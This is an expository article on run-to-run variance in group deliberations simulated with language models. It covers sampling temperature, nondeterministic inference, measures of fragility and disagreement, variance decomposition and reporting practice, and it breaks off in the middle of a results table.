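# Run-to-run variance in deliberations simulated with language models

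## Simulated deliberation and the sources of variation in its outcome

A simulated deliberation is a group discussion in which a language model plays the participants. A researcher writes a short description of each person, has the model speak for each in turn, and counts their votes at the end. Some researchers hope to use these simulations to preview how a panel of citizens would argue about a policy. Run-to-run variance means that the same simulation can end differently when a researcher runs it again.

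In one example, six simulated Koreans discuss whether their country should rely first on stronger penalties and law enforcement or on voluntary efforts by citizens and firms, a question taken from a Korean survey on the environment. Three lean each way at the start. After three rounds, four of the six favour penalties. When the researcher reruns the program without changing anything, four of the six end up favouring voluntary efforts.

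Those two results are only an illustration, but *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to test whether six language models deliberate the way a Korean public does. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recorded identical runs that ended differently. It had two models play the jurors of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*. In one condition, Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model that anyone can download, went through the same trial three times on identical settings. One jury acquitted and two failed to agree. Three runs are far too few to show how often identical trials end differently.

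### From persona prompt to verdict

A run is one complete execution of the simulation, from the first prompt to the verdict. It begins with the persona prompts, which tell the model which person to play. Jang and colleagues told the model that it was a South Korean citizen and gave an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story. Researchers call each simulated participant an agent, but the six agents in a room are usually one model given six different prompts. Some designs mix models. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents, some of which combined models from four companies.

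Before the discussion, each agent in Jang and colleagues' study answers the policy question alone, and the researchers use those answers to assign three agents to each side. The prompt for each speaking turn contains the question, the two positions, the transcript so far, and an instruction to continue in two to four sentences. The program adds the reply to the end of this shared transcript and calls the next agent.

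The transcript is the only thing that connects the agents and their only memory, since the model keeps nothing between calls. As Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, a single changed word in the transcript becomes part of what every later speaker reads. The researcher decides how much of the transcript each agent reads. By default, agents in the five-member committees of Shimao and colleagues saw a window of 15 earlier arguments and a table of every member's current preferences.

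Simulations differ in how they order speakers and arguments. Jang and colleagues drew a new random speaking order for each round. Ersoz let a model pick the next speaker, under a rule that ensured the lone dissenting juror got a turn. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the agents read their peers' first-round arguments in one order and the second-round arguments in the reverse order, because readers, including models, may give extra weight to what comes first or last.

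The words of each speech come from sampling. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, written T, is the setting that controls how random the draw is. A token with score z_i gets the probability

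p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in contention and that their scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the favourite wins 73% of the draws, at T = 0.5 it wins 88%, and at T = 2 only 62%. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for the university's researchers, has a homely example. Asked to complete a sentence about the sun shining and the sky, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will most likely answer "blue" every time, while at 2.0 it may also come up with a peculiar shade of chartreuse. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the model simply takes the most probable token, a procedure that engineers call greedy decoding.

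The draws use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same random numbers and so, in principle, the same words. The model developer Cohere offers a seed setting but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it.

In practice, neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of 0 guarantees the same output twice. According to Anthropic's *Method* reference page for programmers, results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the cause to the way servers process many users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and because computer arithmetic rounds as it goes, a different order gives the tokens slightly different scores. When two tokens are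 nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem with seeded sampling in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Some newer models ignore the temperature setting altogether, including Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

After each round, Jang and colleagues privately ask every agent to choose one of the two positions. They generate these votes at temperature 0 and the speeches at temperature 1, and they leave the votes out of the transcript. In Shimao and colleagues' committees, by contrast, members see one another's preferences throughout.

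A fixed rule then turns the votes into a verdict, the option or statement that the group ends with, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. A majority vote among six agents can tie, so the researcher needs a rule for ties or, like Jang and colleagues, reports the number of agents on each side. Ersoz required unanimity, polled the jury every twelve turns, and declared it hung after three consecutive polls without a change. A jury that stays at eleven to one for conviction would therefore hang under Ersoz's rule, though it would convict under majority rule.

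### Debates with an answer key and deliberations without one

Researchers use this machinery for quite different purposes, and what agreement among the agents is worth depends on the purpose.

In multi-agent debate, agents argue over a question with a known answer, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, in the hope that they will catch one another's mistakes. Because the answer is known, researchers can test whether agreement is evidence of correctness by checking whether groups that agree are right more often than groups that split. Sometimes they are not. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used the Wason task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle and replayed each with agents, one per participant, who started from that participant's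 own first answer. Consensus among the agents did not track whether the group was right, a weakness in their reasoning that Shao could detect because the puzzle has a solution.

Simulated deliberation in the narrower sense concerns questions that have no answer key, such as whether to use penalties or voluntary efforts, or, in Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, which of three designs for universal health coverage a national commission should choose. Facts bear on both questions, but they don't settle how much weight to give to freedom, cost or fairness. Jang and colleagues point out that the reasoning that treats agreement as a sign of correctness does not carry over to deliberation. If all six agents converge on penalties, the arguments may have been good, or the model may have leaned towards penalties before the first agent spoke. The researcher can at best compare the agents with real people, which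 tests whether the simulation resembles a public, not whether the public has the right answer.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for tracing how models change their minds in groups, scores questions that have a reference answer differently from those that don't. Researchers can count moves towards and away from a reference answer, but without one they can describe only how the stances are distributed, how long they persist and how they change. Even the reference answers need some care, since a single model wrote the benchmark's constructed questions and there is no record of independent human checks on their labels.

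In AI-mediated deliberation, real people deliberate, and the model mediates by summarising or steering the discussion or by drafting joint statements for the group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a procedure built around the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. Participants write down their opinions, rank the joint statements that the model drafts from them, criticise the winner and then rank a set of revised drafts. This procedure also has no correct answer to check the outcome against, but participants can refuse a statement that misrepresents them, a safeguard that simulated citizens do not offer. The group's acceptance of a statement does not establish that the statement is true, or that the group would have rejected a rather different one if the model had drafted it.

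The missing answer key matters more because some proposals would treat the verdict of a simulated deliberation as a statement of what real people value, or would value on reflection. A procedure used this way is a value oracle. If the six simulated Koreans favour penalties on one run and voluntary efforts on the next, the oracle has given two incompatible accounts of the same public. Anyone relying on it then needs to know whether the difference came from chance, the phrasing of the question, or a choice the researcher made in setting up the deliberation.

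### The verdict as a function of case, design and seed

It helps to write the verdict as a function of three things:

v = f(c, d, s)

The case, c, consists of the question, the options and the background facts, in the exact words the agents read. The design, d, covers every choice about the procedure, including the model, persona prompts, speaking order, number of rounds, temperature and voting rule. The seed is s. Each kind of variation comes from changing one of the three while holding the others fixed.

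Rerun noise is the variation between runs that share the same case and design, with the seed left to chance. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) measured it in two-party conversations, not in groups. One model played a user discussing a contested topic with a second model, and a third model judged the second model's stance. The study ran 148 such conversations twice with identical settings, and the two verdicts matched 79.1% of the time. On a shared server, the same c, d and s can return a different v for the reasons that Thinking Machines found, so f is not strictly a function. This variation also counts as rerun noise.

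Wording sensitivity is the variation that comes from rephrasing the case without changing its meaning. It is hard to isolate at temperatures above 0 because a reworded prompt shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The same seed then no longer produces comparable draws, and a different verdict could come from the wording or from chance. To remove chance, Shimao and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single machine with greedy decoding and every source of randomness fixed, until exact reruns gave identical results from start to finish. They then wrote each of 12 policy scenarios in 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings by an AI system, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. The committees still often changed their final decision from one version to another, which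 rerun noise cannot explain because exact reruns were identical. It is still debatable whether a rephrasing that passes such a check really means the same thing to a reader.

Design sensitivity is variation caused by choices about the procedure. Jang and colleagues simulated discussions of whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first, with three agents starting on each side, all played by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Every discussion ended with all six agents favoring the environment. When they added one line to the opening-round prompt reminding each agent of the position it had chosen beforehand, no agent changed sides. Neither prompt is clearly the wrong way to simulate a citizen. Speaking order is a less obvious choice of the same type, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares the verdicts that three models reach on moral dilemmas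 when they take turns in different orders.

The boundaries between the three kinds depend on how a researcher sets up the program. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the seed determines which personas take part, which model plays each persona and who acts at each step. The spread between runs with different seeds therefore mixes rerun noise with design sensitivity. The random speaking order in Jang and colleagues' rooms raises the same issue on a smaller scale.

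Whether a source of variation counts as signal or nuisance also depends on the purpose of the study. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) splits the variation in models' answers to single questions into parts due to seeds, prompt wording and differences between models. It treats the differences between models as the signal because its aim is to compare models' cultural leanings. For someone who wants to know what Koreans think about penalties, the same differences are a nuisance, since the choice of model should not affect the answer.

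Any change of design also brings rerun noise, because the new design needs a new run. In the two-party conversations, eight models were tried in the role of the user, and the verdicts of any two matched about 73% of the time. Two runs with the same model matched only 79.1% of the time, so changing the model added about six percentage points to the disagreement that came from rerunning alone.

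## How to measure variation between runs

The verdict of a simulated deliberation is a category, such as "penalties" or one of three designs for health coverage, so a researcher can't take its standard deviation directly. Instead, the researcher completes R runs, counts how often each option wins, and divides each count by R to get that option's share, p_k for option k. Every measure of variation is calculated from these shares.

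### Fragility and pairwise disagreement

Decision fragility is one minus the share of the most common verdict:

fragility = 1 − max p_k

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs, picked at random, reach different verdicts. Both runs end with option k with probability p_k², so

disagreement = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

Suppose that 20 runs split 12, 5 and 3 among three options. The shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the fragility is 0.40. The disagreement is 1 − (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225) = 0.555. This is slightly too low because the formula also pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. Multiplying by R / (R − 1), here 20/19, corrects this and gives 0.584. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 111 of the 190 possible pairs of runs disagree.

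If the 20 runs had split 12 and 8 instead, the fragility would still be 0.40, but the corrected disagreement would fall to 0.505. Fragility does not depend on how the minority verdicts are divided. It is easier to explain, but it is biased low when there are few runs. Suppose a deliberation has two equally likely verdicts, so its true fragility is 0.50. Three runs will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the measured fragility averages only 0.25. The corrected disagreement averages 0.50, which is its true value.

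Neither number identifies the cause of the variation. That depends on what the researcher changed between runs. Shimao and colleagues computed fragility over their 20 wordings of each scenario, so theirs is a measure of wording sensitivity. A fragility of 0.60 in their study means that the most common recommendation appeared under only 40% of the wordings. The same formula applied to 20 identical reruns would measure rerun noise. (They also estimate how fast the committees' preferences drift apart from round to round, which is a separate quantity.)

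Disagreement is a practical measure when there are many cases and little money. Running each case twice gives a usable average across cases, though two runs are too few to measure it well for any one case. In the study that ran 148 two-party conversations twice, the average disagreement was 0.209.

### How many runs are enough

If an option's true share is p, the share observed in R independent runs falls within

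1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p) / R)

of it about 95% of the time. Near an even split this margin is about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and 10 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The option that won 12 runs out of 20 could have a true share anywhere from roughly 39% to 81%, so the researcher cannot yet say that it wins most of the time.

The formula fails when every run agrees, because it gives a margin of zero even though another outcome may still be possible. If another outcome has probability q, R runs will all miss it with probability (1 − q)^R. With three runs, that probability is still 5% when q is 63%. With 20 runs, it is 5% when q is 14%. Ersoz ran each of six configurations of the film jury three times, and in five of them all three juries hung. Taken alone, any one of those five results is compatible with a jury that would usually reach a verdict. Pooling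 all 18 runs, of which 17 hung, gives much better evidence that these juries rarely reach a verdict, but it doesn't show any difference between configurations.

Comparing two designs takes more runs than describing one, because both shares carry error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a study of repeated attempts by coding agents, use the standard formula for the number of runs per condition:

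n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Detecting a difference Δ between two conditions takes about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the false-alarm rate at 5% and the chance of catching a real difference at 80%. For a yes-or-no verdict, σ is at most 0.5. Near an even split, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 98 runs per condition, and a 10-point difference takes about 392.

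The run is the independent unit in a simulated deliberation, because agents in the same run read the same transcript and tend to vote alike. Counting their votes separately overstates the sample size. *A deliberation experiment*, a worked example for the software package LLMRagent, has panels of three agents discuss a four-day working week, with or without a finance director fixated on costs. It runs each version five times and compares the share of individual "yes" votes, which gives 15 votes per version. When m votes in a run have correlation ρ, their average has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as independent votes would give. At ρ = 0.7, the 15 votes carry about as much information as six independent ones. Five runs leave a margin of error of about 44 points on the share of panels that approve.

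### Splitting the variance by source

To separate rerun noise from the effects of design, it is easiest to start with one option, A, and write Y = 1 for a run that ends with A and Y = 0 for any other. Suppose a researcher has two persona panels, runs each with two speaking orders, and repeats every combination so often that the chance of A in each is known:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
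| Panel 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Panel 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Call each combination of panel and order a cell, let p be the chance of A in a run's own cell, and let μ be the overall average, 0.55. Any run's distance from the average then has two parts:

Y − μ = (Y − p) + (p − μ)

Square both sides and average over all runs. The product of the two parts drops out, because within each cell Y − p averages to zero while p − μ stays the same. What remains is

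variance of Y = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between cells

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result that comes up yes with probability p. It is rerun noise, since only the random draws change within a cell. For the four cells it is 0.09, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.09, which average to 0.16.

The variance between cells is the effect of the design, and it has three parts. The panel averages are 0.25 above and below the overall average of 0.55, which contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. The averages for the two speaking orders are 0.15 above and below it, which contributes 0.15² = 0.0225. If these two effects just added up, the cell values would be 0.95, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15. Each true value differs from these by 0.05, because speaking order moves panel 2 by 40 points and panel 1 by only 20. This interaction contributes 0.05² = 0.0025.

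The parts add up to 0.2475, the same as 0.55 × 0.45. Rerun noise accounts for 65% of it, the panel for 25%, the order for 9% and the interaction for 1%.

With two options, the probability that two runs disagree is exactly twice the variance. Two runs drawn from anywhere in the grid disagree 49.5% of the time, and two from the same cell disagree 32% of the time. Subtracting the average disagreement within cells from the disagreement over the whole grid leaves the part due to design. This also works with three or more options, which don't need to be coded as zeros and ones.

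More reruns reduce only the noise. The average of R runs in one randomly chosen cell has a variance around μ of 0.0875 + 0.16/R, which is 0.2475 for one run, 0.1035 for ten and 0.0891 for a hundred. Compared with a single run, endless repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + (noise variance / between-cell variance). In the example with the panels this ceiling is 2.83, so a confidence interval can shrink by up to 41%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the ceiling for tests of programming skill, with problems in place of cells. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. The median ceiling was 1.34, which makes a confidence interval at most 14% narrower.

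The difference comes from how consistent the outcomes are across runs. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models passed about 80% of problems on all five runs or failed them on all five, so there was little variation for repeated runs to average out. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and warn that the result may not hold at higher temperatures. Repeated runs would probably help more with a deliberation on an evenly contested question, sampled at temperature 1.

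In practice a researcher doesn't know the four probabilities and has to estimate them from a few runs, and this makes the design look more important than it is. Even if panel and order had no effect at all, the observed shares would differ from cell to cell by luck. With five runs in each cell of the example, noise inflates the variance among the observed shares by about 27%. Zhou and colleagues use the usual correction:

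design variance = s² − AV / R

where s² is the sample variance of the observed shares and AV is the average variance within cells, with each cell's p(1 − p) multiplied by R / (R − 1). This is the same adjustment that turned 0.555 into 0.584. The corrected figure can come out negative when the design has little effect and runs are few, and it is then best read as "too small to measure". With a single run per cell there is no AV, so noise and interaction are inseparable.

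### Crossed and nested designs

The example is a crossed design, in which every panel is run with every speaking order. In a nested design, each panel has its own orders, as happens when the program reshuffles the speakers for each panel. The researcher can still estimate the variance between panels and the variance between orders within a panel, which would be 0.025 in the example. But that 0.025 combines the variance due to order (0.0225) with the variance due to the interaction (0.0025), and the researcher cannot separate the two afterwards.

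*Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* had the same limit with human raters. Different tutors rated the students on each of four occasions, so the analysis could estimate how students' scores shifted between occasions but not between tutors. Changing two things together is worse than nesting. If panel 1 had used only order 1 and panel 2 only order 2, the shares would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the 80-point gap could come from either the panel or the order.

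*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses a crossed design, though with single respondents and no discussion. It put 15 questions to each of 1,000 personas three times, for 45,000 answers from GPT-5-mini. Persona, wording and answer options stayed the same across the three repetitions, so any difference between a persona's answers to the same question is rerun noise. Three repetitions are far too few to estimate the noise for a single persona-question pair, but across all 15,000 pairs they measure the average noise well.

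Each rerun belongs to a cell, so the results are nested. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that common statistical practice often overlooks this nesting in test data, and it recommends multilevel models, which estimate the variation at all levels together.

### Generalizability theory

Psychometricians developed generalizability theory, set out by Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1972, to handle these problems in exams, where a student's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the student. The theory separates the object of measurement, such as a student, from the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity ratings, uses raters, items and families of tasks as its facets. In a simulated deliberation, the object would be the policy question and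 the facets would be the persona panel, speaking order, wording and run.

The work comes in two stages. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance each facet contributes, as in the split above. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. For the average over n_P panels, n_O orders and R runs per cell, the predicted variance is

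0.0625/n_P + 0.0225/n_O + 0.0025/(n_P n_O) + 0.16/(n_P n_O R)

if the researcher regards the panels and orders as random draws from a large pool with the variances of the example. With a budget of 400 runs:

| Panels | Orders | Runs per cell | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 30 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 16 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 7 points |

Repeating one cell 400 times is the worst and most misleading use of the money. If that cell is panel 1 with order 1, the researcher gets 90% for option A with a margin of error of 3 points, although the average over the grid is 55%.

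*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem in studies that use language models to grade text. Adding items narrows the usual confidence interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of grading model or prompt, so the interval contains the true value less and less often. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. He recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which source of error matters before spending the rest of the budget.

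Some facets should not be averaged over. A facet is random when its levels stand in for others the researcher could equally have drawn, and fixed when the researcher is interested in those particular levels. Messing treats prompt wordings as random, and models and temperatures as fixed. In a simulated public, personas drawn from census data are clearly random, but the model is harder to classify. Researchers don't sample models from a population, and an average over five companies' models is not obviously closer to Korean opinion than any one of them. It is safer to report each model's result separately.

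Researchers often sum up a G-study in one number, the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that belongs to the object of measurement once the design has averaged over the facets:

G = object variance / (object variance + error variance)

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses a version of it to decide whether an audit needs more repeated queries or more models. The coefficient is imprecise when it is estimated from few levels. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) computed one for safety scores from five models, four benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software, and got 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which rules out almost nothing. An estimate from two panels would be even less precise. The split in the worked example is exact only because the probabilities were given, and a real study with two panels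 would show very little about how much panels vary in general.

### Subtracting rerun noise from a comparison

Researchers often measure a design effect by running each case once under each of two conditions and counting how many verdicts flip. Some verdicts would have flipped even if the condition had stayed the same, so researchers need to subtract a baseline from the flip rate. *Instability Floors* (2026), which audits medical AI agents for bias, works out which baseline to use.

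If option A wins with probability p under one condition and q under the other, two runs, one from each condition, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is the flip rate. Two runs under the first condition disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The flip rate minus the average of these two baselines is (p − q)².

Measuring the noise under only one condition takes fewer runs, but it can hide the effect of a change or make it appear negative. In panel 1, for example, switching from order 2, the reference, to order 1 raises the probability of verdict A from 0.7 to 0.9. The flip rate between the two orders is 0.34, while two runs under the reference order disagree with probability 0.42. Subtracting this baseline from the flip rate gives −0.08, as if changing the order had made the verdicts more alike. Subtracting the average of both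 baselines, 0.30, gives an excess of 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 change in A's probability.

The excess is the square of p − q, so it makes real effects look small. A shift of 10 points in the probability of a verdict adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the baseline is not evidence that nothing changed. In the two-party conversations, changing the model that played the user raised disagreement about six points above the level between reruns. If the verdicts had been yes or no and the models equally noisy, six points would correspond to a typical shift of about 25 points in the chance of a given verdict. With enough runs per condition, it is better to compare the shares directly and report p − q with its margin of error.

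### Steady averages and unsteady verdicts

Some studies dismiss rerun noise because their results barely change from seed to seed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, had pairs of models reply in turn to 10,000 forum posts and counted the replies that contained certain phrases. To check for chance variation, they reran one pairing, Google's Gemma replying to Gemma, with ten different seeds. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.18 percentage points for the share of replies with phrases that correct a misunderstanding and 0.31 points for the share with phrases that soften a claim. Both are far smaller than the differences between models that the study is about, so the check is sound for comparing models.

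It says little about whether a single reply would come out the same way twice. An average over 10,000 cases is steady almost whatever the cases do. If every reply were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the average would be only sqrt(0.25 / 10,000), or 0.5 points. Running the sum backwards gives an estimate for single cases. If the replies vary independently, the average noise variance per reply is N × SD², and two runs disagree on a reply with probability

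2 × N × SD² = 2 × 10,000 × 0.0018² ≈ 0.065

About 6.5% of the replies would change classification between two runs, and about 19% would for the softening phrases. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the 6.5% could plausibly be anything from 3% to 22%. The phrases are not verdicts, but verdicts could vary in the same way. If a researcher ran 10,000 deliberations and the overall share of "penalties" moved by 0.31 points, one verdict in five could still be changing on a rerun.

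Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation in both overall success rates and results on individual tasks. They had three models attempt 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified ten times in each combination of two sets of supporting tools and two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the setting. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, plus or minus 1.5 points. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results differed between attempts on more than a third of tasks.

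Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the divergence between runs but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler tools, the typical first difference between two runs came at the 56th token instead of the 5th. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another of the three models, Qwen3-32B, wrote the same 93 tokens and then began a sentence with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Lowering the temperature can also change the average result. With the simpler tools, it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who lowers the temperature to remove noise may therefore be testing a different system.

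Changes in the input also produce errors that cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rephrasing the questions usually moved a model's accuracy by no more than five points, even though many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

How much variation between runs matters depends on the research question. A researcher comparing two models' general leanings over thousands of policy questions can rely on the average, because the variation on individual questions tends to cancel out. This doesn't happen when the researcher has only one question, such as what a simulated public thinks about penalties.

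### Reporting repeated runs

Current guidance comes mostly from testing single models. A report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US standards institute NIST favours explicit statistical models over simple averages, partly because they show where the variance comes from. It illustrates the approach with 22 language models on three benchmarks. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, recommends that researchers treat each output as one draw from a distribution and describe that distribution from repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency separately from accuracy, since a system can fail in the same way every time.

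Zhou and colleagues give the most specific advice. They recommend piloting two or three runs per problem, reporting the noise and between-problem variances alongside the score, and computing intervals by resampling whole problems rather than pooling all runs. In their data, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems and twice the correct width for the problems in the test. They recommend spending any remaining money on more problems.

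That last piece of advice does not work well for deliberation about a single policy, where there are no more problems to add. The budget should go first to more panels, orders and wordings, in line with the D-study results, and to reruns within cells where the verdict is close. A report on such a study should include the voting rule, the model version, the temperature, what changed between runs, and the full tally of verdicts in each cell. With the full tally, readers can compute whichever measure they prefer. Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the tally looks right would let them choose the verdict.

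## Identical reruns and agents that cannot hear each other

When two simulated deliberations end differently, the cause may not be a good argument that came up in only one of them. Two simple controls test this. A researcher can repeat a run with nothing changed to measure how much outcomes vary between identical runs, or let the agents speak without hearing one another to measure how much of the change in their positions depends on conversation.

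### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The variation at temperature 0 starts with rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1230 and 23.4 and gets 1250. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals.

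A model's answers can vary between identical runs because the software splits up additions differently for small and large batches of requests, and the traffic on the server determines the batch size. When Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, the result differed from the one they got when the same row was among 2,048. If the whole batch stays the same, the model's calculation is repeatable to the last bit. A common explanation for the variation is that a graphics chip runs many additions at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this incomplete. Thinking Machines had tested it directly by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one chip, and every result was identical.

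Most of these differences are harmless. If rounding raises one token's score by a tiny amount δ, then at temperature 1 the token's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.01δ for one with probability 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared token probabilities across chips, batch sizes and models, likewise found that the variation was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

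At temperature 0, a single switch between two nearly tied tokens can change everything that follows. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". They diverged further after that, and the most common answer appeared 78 times.

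Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the model ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in a second program for serving models. Not all systems use it, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that a prompt can still produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch.

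Researchers who use a model through a provider's API can't install the remedy themselves, and the provider may change the model or its software between runs. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and supplies a system fingerprint to help users track such changes. GPT-5 is another model whose temperature users cannot set, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). For most simulated deliberations, the practical option is therefore to measure the noise.

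### How often answers change on a plain rerun

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model had repeatable accuracy on every task. They measured agreement on both the raw text and the answer extracted from it, since differently worded replies can choose the same option. Agreement on the extracted answer is the relevant measure for a verdict.

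Fixing the seed doesn't necessarily make results repeatable either. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested committees of three agents on 100 school maths problems at temperature 0.7, and repeated the test with the same seed, model and prompts. A new voting method scored 87% and a standard one 84% in the first run, but both scored 85% in the second.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured the noise in single answers by asking GPT-4o each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark three times, in identical and separate calls. Two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time (95% interval 17.8 to 27.1%). On 62 questions, at least one of the three answers differed from the others. Together the two figures imply that about 53 questions split two to one and about nine produced three different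 answers.

Jang and colleagues did something similar with opinions, asking their simulated Koreans a policy question and then asking it three more times with no discussion in between. The models ran at temperature 0 and only had to copy out one of two positions, which each persona saw in the same order every time. Even so, 16% of answers changed (5 to 30% across the six models). The changes largely cancelled out, and groups that started three against three stayed close to an even split.

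These percentages shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the models, questions and number of options differ. But they are large enough to matter for a group of six. If each of six agents independently had a 16% chance of changing its answer, at least one would do so in about 65% of groups, even without any discussion.

### Six agents in a room and six agents alone

Jang and colleagues wanted to know how much of the opinion change in a simulated discussion comes from the discussion itself. They started from a pool of 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. They took eight questions from two national surveys, four on the environment and four on Korea's low birth rate, and reduced each to two opposing positions. They used six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6-sol) plus Qwen-3.8-flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1.

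For each question, they filled 20 rooms with six personas each, three on each side, and ran the three-round debate, for 18 speeches per room. With GPT-6-sol, seven of the eight questions had enough personas on both sides. On the eighth, nearly all the personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental leave benefits.

The debates looked productive. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. Jang and colleagues then ran the same rooms as sealed monologues. The personas, the instructions and the number of turns stayed the same, but the space in the prompt that had held the transcript now held only the agent's own earlier speeches. With GPT-6-sol, the average number of agents (out of six) who favoured the first position after three rounds was:

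| Choice (first position against second) | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
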